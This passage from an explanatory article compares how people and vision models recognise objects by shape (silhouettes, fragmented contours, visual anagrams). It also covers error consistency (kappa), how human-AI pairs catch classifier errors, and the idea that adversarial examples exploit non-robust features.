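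Training rewards only correct labels, so it encourages a network to learn the arrangement of parts only for photographs that can't be classified from small patches. Some photographs are like this, since the standard ResNet-50 trained by Hermann and colleagues was right on its first guess 76.6% of the time, about 15 points more than the best BagNet. The extra accuracy could come from using arrangement, or just from using somewhat larger patches. The BagNets resembled VGG-16 and two deeper networks in the kinds of errors they made and in how parts of an image interacted. This suggested to Brendel and Bethge that better tuning explained most of deep networks' progress over older patch-based methods.

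### The first tests with silhouettes

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) had already tested this more directly in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. Their pictures included plain black silhouettes of 40 objects, half animals and half artefacts, which people recognised easily. In one experiment they disrupted the global shape of the figures but kept the local features. Human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as they had for the intact shapes. When the researchers instead changed the contour locally, people still had no difficulty, but the networks stopped classifying the figures correctly.

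The researchers concluded that such networks have access to the relations between nearby edges but not to the shape of the whole object. The experiment shows only that the networks' answers did not depend on global shape. Still, neither a general difficulty with silhouettes nor their unfamiliarity easily explains both results, since the same networks performed as before when the figure no longer made sense to a person.

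Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, applied the idea to animal silhouettes. They cut each silhouette across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves, which kept most of the contour but meant the animal's parts no longer fitted together. As their title indicates, the networks lacked people's sensitivity to the rearrangement. However, the method doesn't work on symmetrical figures, because flipping half of one changes nothing, and a black silhouette can hide smaller changes in how the parts are arranged.

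### Plain silhouettes and filled outlines

In September 2026 the journal *iScience* published a much larger comparison by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues. Biyu He leads the group at New York University's Grossman School of Medicine. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, the team altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks with varied designs and training. Some pictures were solid black silhouettes, and some showed only a surface pattern, such as fur, with no recognisable outline. Others filled the frame with rows of small objects, which kept the inner detail but destroyed the usual outline.

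None of the networks reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and all of them did worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object. Models trained on images together with text were more human-like overall, but dpa-AFX reports that they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or had to be judged by itself. This ranking doesn't show the size of the gap, so a network that did worse than people could be three points behind them or near chance.

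In a follow-up experiment, the team filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named the cat or the butterfly, but most of the models failed. The German public radio station Deutschlandfunk (2026) lists crossword puzzle, window grille and chain mail among the models' answers.

This result is weaker evidence that models can't recognise shape than the silhouettes are, because a field of crosses suggests other objects and a solid black interior doesn't. Crossword puzzles, window screens and chain mail are all ImageNet categories, so a classifier trained on those categories already had labels that fit the crosses, and it could give only one answer. The filled outline is effectively another conflict image, with crosses in place of the elephant skin, and a model could be excellent at recognising silhouettes and still answer "chain mail".

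The plain silhouettes don't have this problem, but training sets rarely include such images. A low score may therefore mean either that the network never learned to represent outlines or that its last layer never learned to classify objects from them.

### How much retraining closes the gap?

One way to tell these apart is to freeze the network and retrain only its last layer. If accuracy then rises sharply, the network was already encoding the shape. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) did this as part of a study of shading, *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*. They took 100 three-dimensional computer models of objects, ten for each of ten categories, and made pictures of each from 12 directions. They covered every view with each of 100 textures from objects in the same categories. One version of each picture kept the shading and the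 shadows that parts of the object cast on each other. The other was a flat cut-out filled with the texture.

| Share of pictures named by their shape | With shading | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| People, told to name the shape | 92% | 87% |
| Five networks, average | 46% | 35% |

The networks were three versions of ResNet-50 with different training and two transformers. They received no instruction, and most of the pictures contained a misleading texture, so some of their failures may reflect a preference for texture. But Cutler and colleagues show that following the texture can't account for the whole gap between the networks and humans. On the flat pictures, the networks named the texture 27% of the time. Even if all those answers counted as correct shape answers, the average would be only about 61%, and no single network would reach the human figure.

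The team then took the best of the five, a vision transformer trained on about 300 million images, and retrained its last layer on the shaded pictures. Its accuracy on shaded pictures rose from 62% to 97.7%. It also named 83.4% of the flat pictures, though it had not been trained on any. Only the last layer had changed, so the transformer must already have encoded most of the shape information this task needs, but its original last layer had given that information too little weight. When the researchers retrained all the weights, accuracy was above 97% in every condition, higher than people's.

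That last comparison favours the network, because it was tested on the same 100 objects it had trained on, while the people had no such practice. Comparing the network before and after retraining is safer, and suggests that much of this transformer's shortfall was in how it used shape. Only the transformer was retrained, so it is unknown whether the same is true of the three ResNets.

Shading also helped people most at unusual viewing angles, whereas it helped networks more at the usual ones. From the front or the side, people named 95% of objects with or without shading. From unusual angles, such as from behind, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. The networks gained about 12 points from shading at the usual angles and 8 points at the unusual ones. Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional shape, which matters most when the outline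 is uninformative, and that networks treat it as one more surface pattern.

There are two reasons for caution. People already scored 95% at the usual angles, so shading had little room to help them there. And when the researchers retrained only the last layer, using just the usual angles, the transformer's pattern became like the human one, with shading adding about 12 points at the usual angles and 14 or 15 at the unusual ones. Since this reversed the difference without changing the underlying features, the original result is weak evidence that the network can't represent solid form.

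### Outlines in fragments

A person can usually recognise a drawing of a pan after someone has rubbed out most of the line. The visual system joins the separate pieces into one continuous form, a process vision scientists call contour integration. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in 50 people and 1,038 networks, probably the largest comparison of this kind. About half of the networks came from public collections, and the team trained the rest, some on only a few hundred images.

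The researchers extracted the contours of everyday objects on plain backgrounds and replaced the lines with separate elements. They used nine densities, from 12% to 100% of the number of elements that would fit without overlapping. Half of the people saw short line segments that followed the contour, and the other half saw dots (the paper calls them phosphenes), which have no direction. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by noise, and people then chose from 12 categories, so guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

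The researchers tested some networks as they were, mapping their ImageNet labels onto the 12 categories. In a second test, they froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its second-to-last layer, using ten fragmented pictures per category. The table shows accuracies taken from the curves they fitted to the results for people and for the networks tested as they were.

| Elements shown | People | Networks with a newly trained classifier | Networks as they were |
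|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | about 21% | about 25% | about 7% |
| 35% | about 52% | about 35% | about 11% |
| 100% | about 83% | about 44% | about 15% |

People and networks both recognised the original colour pictures almost perfectly. On the fragments, most networks scored barely above chance without the new classifier. Adding it helped a good deal, so part of the failure was again in the last step. But even with every element in place, the average network stayed far below people, and here retraining did not close the gap. With the fewest elements, the networks did slightly better than people, though both did poorly.

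Accuracy varied widely between networks. It correlated with the number of images in a network's training set at r = 0.81, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation, and networks trained on around five billion images began to approach human accuracy. Computation per image mattered less, and the family of architecture less still. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, did almost as well as people without any additional training. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, a later conference abstract on the same experiment, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) wrote more bluntly that all the networks fell far below people on the fragments. They were referring to the 1,038 networks, which did not include GPT-4o.

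Comparing accuracy on segments and dots helps show whether the trouble lies in joining the pieces, which low accuracy alone would not show. Segments and dots mark the same places on the outline, but only segments show its direction, so an observer who joins elements into lines should do better with segments. People did much better with segments. The networks also did better on average, but by less, and those with the largest advantage for segments were also the most accurate. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this advantage "integration bias", and it grew with the size of the training set (r = 0.59).

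The correlation is compatible with the more accurate networks joining contours as people do, but better networks might also gain more from any extra information in a picture, and a segment carries more information than a dot. The researchers' conclusion that contour integration underlies human-like recognition is also stronger than their data on colour pictures suggest, because networks that hardly integrate contours named those pictures as well as people did. Herzog and colleagues themselves conclude that objects can be recognised without contour integration, and that recognition and contour integration might be separate processes in people too.

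### The same pieces, two different animals

The results so far mostly favour people. The best evidence in models' favour comes from pictures that keep the detail and test how the parts are arranged. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

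An image generator makes such a pair by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. To do this, it computes two corrections, one that would make the image more like a wolf and one that would make the rearranged image more like an elephant. It puts the second correction back into the original order, adds it to the first and applies the sum. After many steps, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

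The two pictures in each pair contain the same pieces, so a model that judged each piece separately and added up the results would give both pictures the same answer. It could still get one picture in each pair right, or half of all pictures. The researchers therefore count a pair only if the model names both animals correctly, and they call the share of such pairs the Configural Shape Score. With nine animal categories, random guessing would score about 1.2% (1 in 81). The researchers tested 86 trained models on 72 pairs.

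| Model | How it was trained | Pairs correct, out of 72 | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Matching pictures to text | 56 | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Photographs without labels | 44 | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled photographs | 17 | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs | 12 | 16.7% |
| BagNet-33 | Labelled photographs | 4 | 5.6% |

The best models came close to the people in the study, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds. SigLIP and the ordinary ViT-B/16 have similar designs and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (75.0% and 76.4%), yet one solved more than three times as many pairs as the other. So two models with similar accuracy on photographs can differ greatly in an ability that the photographs don't test.

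The score is a demanding measure because a pair counts only if the model names both animals. ResNet-50 did so in 12 pairs, but it may have named one of the two in any number of the other 60, so its accuracy on single pictures could be anywhere from 17% to 58%. Still, it seldom changed its answer correctly when the pieces moved.

A model might solve the pairs without using the whole arrangement, because new contours appear where two pieces meet, and these differ between the two pictures. Doshi and colleagues point out that the BagNets still scored near chance, even though their patches extend across the joins. That rules out very small clues at the borders, but not clues of intermediate size. Each piece is 64 pixels wide, so a trunk or an ear that spans two neighbouring pieces would be too large for BagNet-33 but much smaller than a whole elephant.

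An experiment on DINOv2 partly answers this. In a transformer, patches of the image exchange information through a mechanism called attention, and researchers can block some of these connections while the model is running. When each patch could exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, the score collapsed, most of all when this was done in the middle layers. Blocking only the nearby connections made little difference. DINOv2's patches are 14 pixels wide, so the connections that mattered spanned more than about 28 pixels, a distance that can still be shorter than the animal. Long connections mattered less in the ordinary ViT-B/16, which solved few of the anagram pairs, than in DINOv2, which did well.

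The researchers also compared the models' internal responses to different pictures. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another model trained on pictures and text, two pictures made of the same pieces produced similar responses. By the last layers, sharing pieces no longer mattered, and two different pictures of wolves produced more similar responses. In ResNet-50, shared pieces dominated the responses through to the last layers. In *When Models See Wholes*, a conference abstract, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) add that the successful models preserve information about where things are into their deeper layers. The less successful models presumably need this information too in order to relate parts to a whole.

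Shape bias and anagram score correlated at r = 0.64 across all 86 models, but training on repainted images raises a network's shape bias considerably and hardly changes its anagram score. Two other methods of raising shape bias did no better. A network can therefore learn to prefer shape when it conflicts with texture without becoming much better at recognising an object from the arrangement of its parts.

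### Telling the object from its background

To recognise an object from its outline, an observer first has to treat the outline as the edge of the object and not of the space around it. Psychologists call this figure-ground organisation. People tend to see a region as the figure if other regions surround it or if it bulges outwards.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports how 25 frozen vision transformers encode the distinction between object and background. For each model, the researchers trained a simple classifier on ordinary photographs to predict whether a patch belonged to the object or the background, using the model's internal response to that patch. They then applied the classifier, without retraining, to versions of the photographs in which random textures or colours filled both regions. If the models had been separating objects from backgrounds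 by texture, the classifier should have failed.

For most of the models, accuracy didn't fall much on the refilled pictures. The best, BEiT-3-L, scored 98.1% on photographs and 98.6% on the refilled versions, while the weakest, FlexiViT-B, fell from 95.8% to 85.8%. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because always picking the region of a certain size as the object would score 94.4% on the refilled pictures, provided the locations of the regions were known perfectly. About a third of the models did no better than that.

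Artificial pictures give a better test. When the figure was a random shape surrounded by background, BEiT-3-L's classifier reached 98.6%, against 66.0% for the rule based on size. It had never been trained on such shapes, and they were not recognisable objects. Bulging regions had a weaker influence: accuracies ranged from 55.5% to 73.0%, where the simple rules reached 55% at most. Symmetry had no clear effect, and scores stayed between 50% and 57%. (Researchers disagree about how strongly symmetry influences people, too.)

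These transformers encode which side of a contour is the object, partly by using shape. That contradicts the broad claim that networks register only texture and small edges. It does not show that they recognise objects by outline, because the study did not test people, did not ask the models to name objects and did not examine whether they use this information when they classify. Models trained to recognise labelled objects were generally weaker at encoding which side is the object, except for the DeiT-III family.

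### Which models still fall short, and why

The deficit is clearest in convolutional networks and transformers trained only on labelled photographs. Their answers change too little when the parts of an object move, and most of them do badly with fragmented outlines even after a classifier has been trained for the task. The deficit is smaller in models trained on text or on large collections of unlabelled images, and the best of these handle the arrangement of painted parts in anagrams nearly as well as people. But none of the networks in the *iScience* study matched people on plain silhouettes, which show only an object's edge. The two results are compatible because the pieces of an anagram still contain painted detail, which silhouettes lack.

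Researchers disagree about whether the remaining gap comes from the design of the networks or from their training. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks, in which information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, will remain biased towards texture whatever data they are trained on, and that only new architectures can change this. The anagram results partly support him, since all the top-scoring models are transformers. But the models trained on text were also transformers, so the comparison can't separate the effects of design and training. The ordinary ViT-B/16 scored poorly despite being a transformer, so that design isn't enough on its own.

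The contour study is harder to reconcile with his view, because it found that the amount of training data mattered much more than architecture. The team also trained ResNet-18, a small feed-forward convolutional network, on ImageNet pictures together with fragmented versions of them. This network became better at recognising fragments, and more likely to follow shape in conflict images, than the ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures. It lost a little accuracy on ordinary colour pictures.

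Lonnqvist and colleagues suspect that the content of the training images matters as well as their number. People constantly see objects partly hidden behind other objects, whereas photographers tend to choose a clear view. A network trained on internet photographs seldom has to complete a broken outline, which may be why it needs billions of images to learn how.

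## Do people and models of equal accuracy err on the same images?

The tests so far compare totals, such as how many silhouettes, fragments or anagrams each observer names. The overlap between two observers' errors is better evidence of whether they use the same cues, and it also determines how well one can check the other.

### Agreement beyond chance

Call the two observers' accuracies p₁ and p₂, and say that they agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on a share p₁p₂ of the images and both are wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Chance alone therefore produces

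expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement above this level, as a fraction of the most that could lie above it:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The formula is Cohen's kappa, a statistic for comparing raters, applied here to whether each answer is right or wrong. The shape-follower and the texture-follower from the first section, each right 90% of the time, agreed on 82% of the photographs, the share expected by chance, so their κ is zero. If they had agreed on 94.6%, κ would have been 0.126 ÷ 0.18 = 0.7. A negative κ means that two observers share fewer errors than expected by chance.

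Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a way to picture these values. Suppose the second observer copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on a share s of the images, and on the rest is right or wrong independently, with the same accuracy. Agreement is certain on the copied images and stays at the chance level elsewhere, so

observed agreement = s + (1 − s) × expected agreement

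Substituting this into the formula for κ gives κ = s. So for two equally accurate observers, a κ of 0.7 is the value we would get if one copied 70% of the other's results.

Such a value can arise without any copying, though, so similar errors can't prove a similar strategy. Suppose our two observers keep their separate cues, but a fifth of the photographs are so dim that both can only guess between cat and elephant. Both are always right on the clear photographs, so each still scores 90%. They now agree on all the clear photographs and on half of the dim ones, 90% in total. Because the same photographs are difficult for both, κ is 0.08 ÷ 0.18 = 0.44, even though they share no cue.

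Two observers who share a strategy should err on the same images, but only as far as each observer is consistent. People blink, lose concentration and press the wrong key, and two people with the same strategy would not make these slips on the same images. A model should therefore be judged against the κ between two people, which is far below 1. Machines vary less than people. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) compares repeated runs of six vision-language models on a path-following test in which the answer is a sequence of eight colours. Between two runs of the same model, κ ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When both runs failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, so most of these errors were not random.

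The identical sequences of wrong answers add information to κ, which records only whether each answer was right. If one observer labels a picture of a bear "dog" and the other labels it "oven", κ counts that as agreement.

### The first comparison with networks

In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues applied κ to the answers from the cue-conflict experiment, counting an answer as right if it named the shape. On average, κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50.

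Between ResNet-50 and another network, CORnet-S, κ was 0.711. This is striking because CORnet-S has feedback connections, which ResNet-50 lacks, and had the leading score on Brain-Score, a benchmark for how well networks predict primates' brain activity and behaviour. By κ, CORnet-S resembled people no more than ResNet-50 did (0.066), and AlexNet, from 2012, scored slightly higher than either (0.080). The largest κ the researchers found, 0.793, was between two networks of different families and depths, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18.

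They concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies, while the networks all use much the same one. All of the networks were trained on ImageNet photographs, and the result dates from a period when nearly every vision model was.

### The ceiling that accuracy imposes

κ depends on accuracy even though it subtracts chance agreement, because two observers can't agree on every image if one is right more often than the other. On black silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time and ResNet-50 54%. One must therefore have been right and the other wrong on at least 21% of the silhouettes, so agreement cannot exceed 0.79. Agreement expected by chance is 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.52, so κ cannot exceed (0.79 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.56, whatever strategies the two use.

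The same calculation, with the accuracies that Geirhos and colleagues list for their three kinds of altered picture, gives some very low ceilings.

| Pictures | People, average accuracy | ResNet-50, accuracy | Expected agreement | Highest possible agreement | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Conflict images | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
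| Line drawings | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

On the conflict images, ResNet-50 could have reached a κ of only about 0.12 with people, and its 0.068 is more than half of that. CORnet-S was right as often as ResNet-50, so their accuracies did not limit the κ between them. Even the two people with the most unequal scores, 0.62 and 0.86, could have reached 0.42. The contrast between 0.331 among people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50 therefore mostly reflects that ResNet-50 seldom names the shape when the texture disagrees, which its shape bias had already shown. The contrast is poor evidence that people and ResNet-50 also differ in which images are hard for them.

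The same caution applies to a ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures, which had a shape bias of 81% and a κ of 0.195 with people. Its errors may well have become more like people's, but the shape answer is scored as correct on this test, so a stronger shape bias also raised its accuracy and the highest κ it could reach.

The ceiling also limits models that do better than people. If people are right on 72% of a set of images, a model that is right on 95% of them cannot have a κ above 0.24. A perfect model always has a κ of 0, because its rate of agreement with a person equals the person's accuracy, which is also the rate expected by chance. Such a model looks less human than a mediocre one only because it makes fewer mistakes. Models now beat people on some kinds of distorted image, including those in a 2025 benchmark called LAION-C.

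Klein and colleagues suggest choosing images on which people are right half the time. In their statistical model, κ then equals the share of copied results even if people and the vision model differ in accuracy. This makes κ easier to interpret but doesn't remove its ceiling. A vision model that is right on 95% of such images still can't score above 0.1. The best remedy is to compare observers of similar accuracy, or at least to report the ceiling next to κ.

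This problem is worse for measures that don't subtract chance agreement. *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks* compares people with standard networks on a task about three-dimensional shape, using cosine similarity between the networks' responses and people's average accuracy on each trial. Individual people score 0.96 against the rest of the group, and the ImageNet-trained convolutional networks score 0.85. But the networks were right on only 70% of trials, while people were right on 89%. If a response counts as 1 when right and 0 when wrong, a network with 70% accuracy can score about 0.84 even if its errors are unrelated to people's. The difference in accuracy could therefore account for nearly all of the reported gap.

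### Models trained on far more pictures

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 52 models, 90 people and 17 kinds of altered image. By then the best models were more accurate than people on most of these kinds of image, but their errors still resembled people's less than one person's errors resembled another's. The exception was sketches, where CLIP and a convolutional network trained on 940 million images were the first models whose errors were closer to people's than to those of the standard networks.

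The 17 sets fell into two groups. On sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, conflict images and blurred photographs, people were generally more accurate than the models, and a model's accuracy predicted its κ almost perfectly. On the other 12 sets, which included rotated, noisy and falsely coloured photographs, the models were more accurate than people, and the better models did not err more like people. The ceiling on κ would push the results in this direction even if better models did not come to see more as people do, because it rises as a model's accuracy approaches human accuracy and falls as the model improves beyond it.

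The study offers another explanation for the similarity among networks. Networks trained on the same photographs may learn the same shortcuts, which are rules that work on familiar images but fail when conditions change. If so, the training images should matter more than the design. The researchers found evidence for this. Two networks of the same design, one trained on photographs and the other on repainted pictures, shared fewer errors than two networks of different designs with the same training.

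That study reported no margins of error for the κ values of individual models. Klein and colleagues estimated them by bootstrapping. They drew a same-sized set of images at random from the original set, with replacement, recalculated κ, and repeated this many times, taking the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They also simulated pairs of observers whose true κ was 0.5. Even with 400 images, the interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference that the 2021 study had found between people and machines. Some conditions in that study contained only 160 images.

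Averaging over 17 sets helps, and the main finding held. People are more consistent with one another than any of the 52 models is with people. The order of the models is less certain, because every model's interval overlapped its neighbour's. On Brain-Score, which uses the same human data, any model ranked second to tenth could have been second. Klein and colleagues advise using at least 1,000 images per observer, with accuracies around 75% and no higher than 90%. Above 90%, observers make so few errors that a handful of images determines the result.

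The newest values come from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026). When the researchers gave OpenCLIP shrunken or blurred pictures, without retraining it, its errors became more humanlike than those of Imagen, the previous leader. Imagen is an image generator that had been turned into a classifier, and some took its lead as a hint that human vision also works by generating what it expects to see. But Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels.

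| Observer | κ with people | Accuracy on the altered images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion parameters | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures blurred | 0.37 | 72% |

The researchers' explanation is that people never received all the detail in the images. People saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, through the optics of the eye, and human vision loses most fine detail at such short exposures. The researchers chose the amount of blur that gave the best κ, which would normally make the result suspect. However, a filter based on older measurements of human contrast sensitivity, which used none of these images, did almost as well (κ = 0.365).

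Blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to exactly the human level, which raised the maximum possible κ and may explain part of the gain. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the average accuracies before blurring, 78% and 72%, would permit a κ of 0.84, though the mismatch is likely to be larger within particular sets. Wolff and colleagues calculate that a model could reach a κ of at most 0.674 on this benchmark, at an accuracy of 67%. That is well above the 0.43 between individual people, presumably because an ideal imitator would err where most people err, without the additional mistakes particular to each person.

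Much of the apparent difference in strategy was therefore a difference in how much detail reached each observer. A gap of 0.06 in κ remains, measured for one model on objects from 16 familiar categories.

There is less evidence from other tasks that the difference has nearly disappeared. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) correlates the errors of people and models on six chart-reading tests. Every model's errors correlated with people's far less than the variability in the human data would allow. GPT-4V, an older model, matched people best when questions without a valid answer were included, so the result may not hold for current models. Reading a chart also takes arithmetic and language, so errors that differ from people's may not come from vision.

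### What different errors are worth

A researcher who wants a model of human vision will see a low κ as a failure, but someone who only wants correct answers may prefer it. If a person and a model each sort photographs into two categories with 90% accuracy, and their errors are unrelated (κ = 0), they are both right on 81% of the photographs and both wrong on 1%. An answer they agree on is therefore right 81 ÷ 82 = 98.8% of the time. With a κ of 0.7, they agree on 94.6% of the photographs but are both wrong on 7.3%, so an answer they agree on is right 92.3% of the time, only slightly more often than the 90% for either alone.

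Agreement shows which answers to trust, but it doesn't help when the observers disagree. The unrelated pair disagrees on 18% of the photographs, and each observer is right on half of those. Choosing between their answers by coin toss would make the pair 90% accurate, the same as either observer alone. To do better, they need some reason to prefer one answer, such as how confident each observer is.

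Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built this into a statistical model. They added noise of four strengths to 1,200 photographs. Then 145 people named the objects and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and five convolutional networks gave a score for each of 16 categories. The researchers used these answers to estimate how strongly the evidence available to two observers was correlated. This correlation serves a similar purpose to κ but is a different measure. It was about 0.7 between two people, 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks, and about 0.4 between a person and a network. On some images, at most one of six people was right, without confidence, while at least four of the five networks were. On others, all six people were right and confident, and at most one network was.

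Under their formula, combining two equally good observers multiplies the strength of the evidence, a quantity like d′, by √(2 ÷ (1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation, so a lower correlation gives a larger gain. For two people, ρ is 0.7 and the gain is 8%. For a person and a network, ρ is 0.4 and the gain is 20%. With no correlation, the gain would be 41%, which is how the observer in the first section raised d′ from 2.56 to 3.6 by adding up two independent cues.

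A person paired with a network outperforms both two people and two networks only if the person and the network are about equally good. With the correlations Steyvers and colleagues used in their predictions, the network's evidence has to be roughly 0.8 to 1.4 times as strong as the person's. Within this range, a network that is somewhat worse than a person can still be a better partner than another person, and a person can still help a network that is better than people. AlexNet was often too weak to help more than a second person would.

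Confidence mattered a good deal. At the highest noise level, mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when an algorithm combined only their answers, and 74.8% when it also used confidence scores and corrected for each side's typical confusions. The people never saw the networks' answers.

More recently, Liu, Wei and colleagues tested an even simpler rule, which replaced a classifier's answer with an online worker's whenever the classifier's confidence was low. Their paper, *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023; final version 2025), used 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories. Three sets of workers' labels were about 82% accurate. Thirteen versions of the classifier, each trained with a different method for coping with faulty labels, were 84.5% to 90% accurate.

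| Classifier | Alone | With one worker (about 82% alone) | With the most helpful second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.0% | 90.1% | 87.3% |
| Best of the thirteen | 90.0% | 92.7% | 91.1% |

The less accurate partner helped more. These pairs also did better than either the person or the machine alone, which is the stricter test that *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* sets for such combinations. Many studies show only that people do better with a machine's advice, which proves little if the machine is more accurate than they are, since they could improve just by following it.

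Liu and colleagues do not report κ, but it can be calculated from their figures. At least one member of the pair was right on 95.8% of photographs when the ordinary classifier was paired with a worker, and on 92.3% when it was paired with the best of the thirteen. Together with the individual accuracies, these figures imply a κ of about 0.1 for the classifier and the worker, and 0.56 for the two classifiers. The ceiling on κ does not explain the difference, since the worker and the ordinary classifier were only three percentage points apart in accuracy.

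Some of this independence may have nothing to do with perception. The workers often disagreed among themselves, and at least some of their mistakes were probably careless, which no classifier would share. This doesn't matter for catching errors, but it makes the study weaker evidence than it seems that people and machines see differently. The researchers also seem to have chosen the confidence threshold on the same photographs they used to measure the gains, so the gains might be slightly smaller on new photographs.

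A second model can sometimes replace the person as a check on the first. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) examines errors that current vision-language models make when they click on items in a picture. A second run of the same model repeated 64% to 83% of them. Comparing GPT-6.1 with a second run of itself exposed 4 of its 23 errors, while comparing it with a different model exposed 14. The exact shares are uncertain with so few errors, but asking the same model twice is evidently a poor way to check it.

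### Errors that people don't expect

People who supervise a model seldom look at every image. They usually check the ones that seem difficult to them, which works badly if the model tends to err on different images. In the earlier example, where a person and a model are each right 90% of the time, the relevant images are the ones the model gets wrong.

| | κ = 0.7 | κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The person would get the image right, and could correct the model | 27% | 90% |
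| The person would get the image wrong too, and might have marked it as difficult | 73% | 10% |

If the person's errors and the model's are unrelated, the person can correct most of the model's mistakes by looking at the images but has little idea which images to check. The person would get only one in ten of the model's mistakes wrong too, the same proportion as among the images the model gets right.

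Liu and colleagues found something close to this in their photographs. They ranked the images by how many of the other classifiers got each one right, and people's accuracy hardly changed from one end of the ranking to the other. The reverse did not hold: images that took people longer to label, or on which they disagreed, were harder for the classifiers as well. A picture that looks hard to a person is thus a reasonable one to check, but one that looks easy is not necessarily safe. (This is an inference from who was right on which images. The study did not ask people to predict the classifiers' errors, and practice with a particular model might improve such predictions.)

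The classifiers' confidence was a much better guide. When it rose by ten points, their accuracy rose by about ten points and people's by about one. That is why handing the low-confidence images to a worker raised accuracy, even though workers were right less often than the classifiers overall.

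## Are the regularities that only machines use real?

Most of the networks in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment correctly named some noisy photographs that nearly everyone got wrong, so they must have picked up something that people missed. Besides outlines and textures, which people can point to, networks use patterns that nobody can. Researchers disagree about whether these patterns are properties of the objects, coincidences in one collection of images, or by-products of the networks' processing.

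### Small changes that reverse an answer

Much of the disagreement is about adversarial examples, which are images altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. In the best-known case, a network labelled an altered photo of a panda a "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. To make such an image, an algorithm calculates how the network's scores would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. It then shifts every pixel in the direction that favours the wrong category, and repeats the process many times within a fixed limit on the total change.

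Researchers had mostly treated these failures as defects of the networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the alterations work because they change patterns that really predict the category.

In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number. Suppose there are two categories, coded y = +1 and y = −1, and f is scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

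average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

It is robust if it stays useful after the most damaging change δ that the rules allow:

average of the lowest possible y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. The researcher chooses which changes to allow, usually ones too small for people to see, so whether a feature counts as robust depends on that choice.

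A pattern can be both informative and invisible. Suppose each image has 10,000 pixels. In one category every pixel is brighter by 0.02 on average, and in the other darker by 0.02, while each pixel also varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel carries almost no information about the category. But the sum of all the pixels averages +200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right category 97.7% of the time. Shifting every pixel by 0.04 in the wrong direction, a twenty-fifth of its standard deviation, swaps the two averages, and the same rule is then right only 2.3% of the time. In the terms above, ρ is 0.89 and the value after the worst change is −0.89.

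### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such patterns. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled pictures, including the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They picked a target category for each training picture, altered the picture slightly until the network assigned it to the target, and gave it the target's label. In one version the target was random, and in the other it was the next category in a fixed order, so every bird was labelled "cat" and every deer "dog". To a person, the pictures look unaltered but mislabelled.

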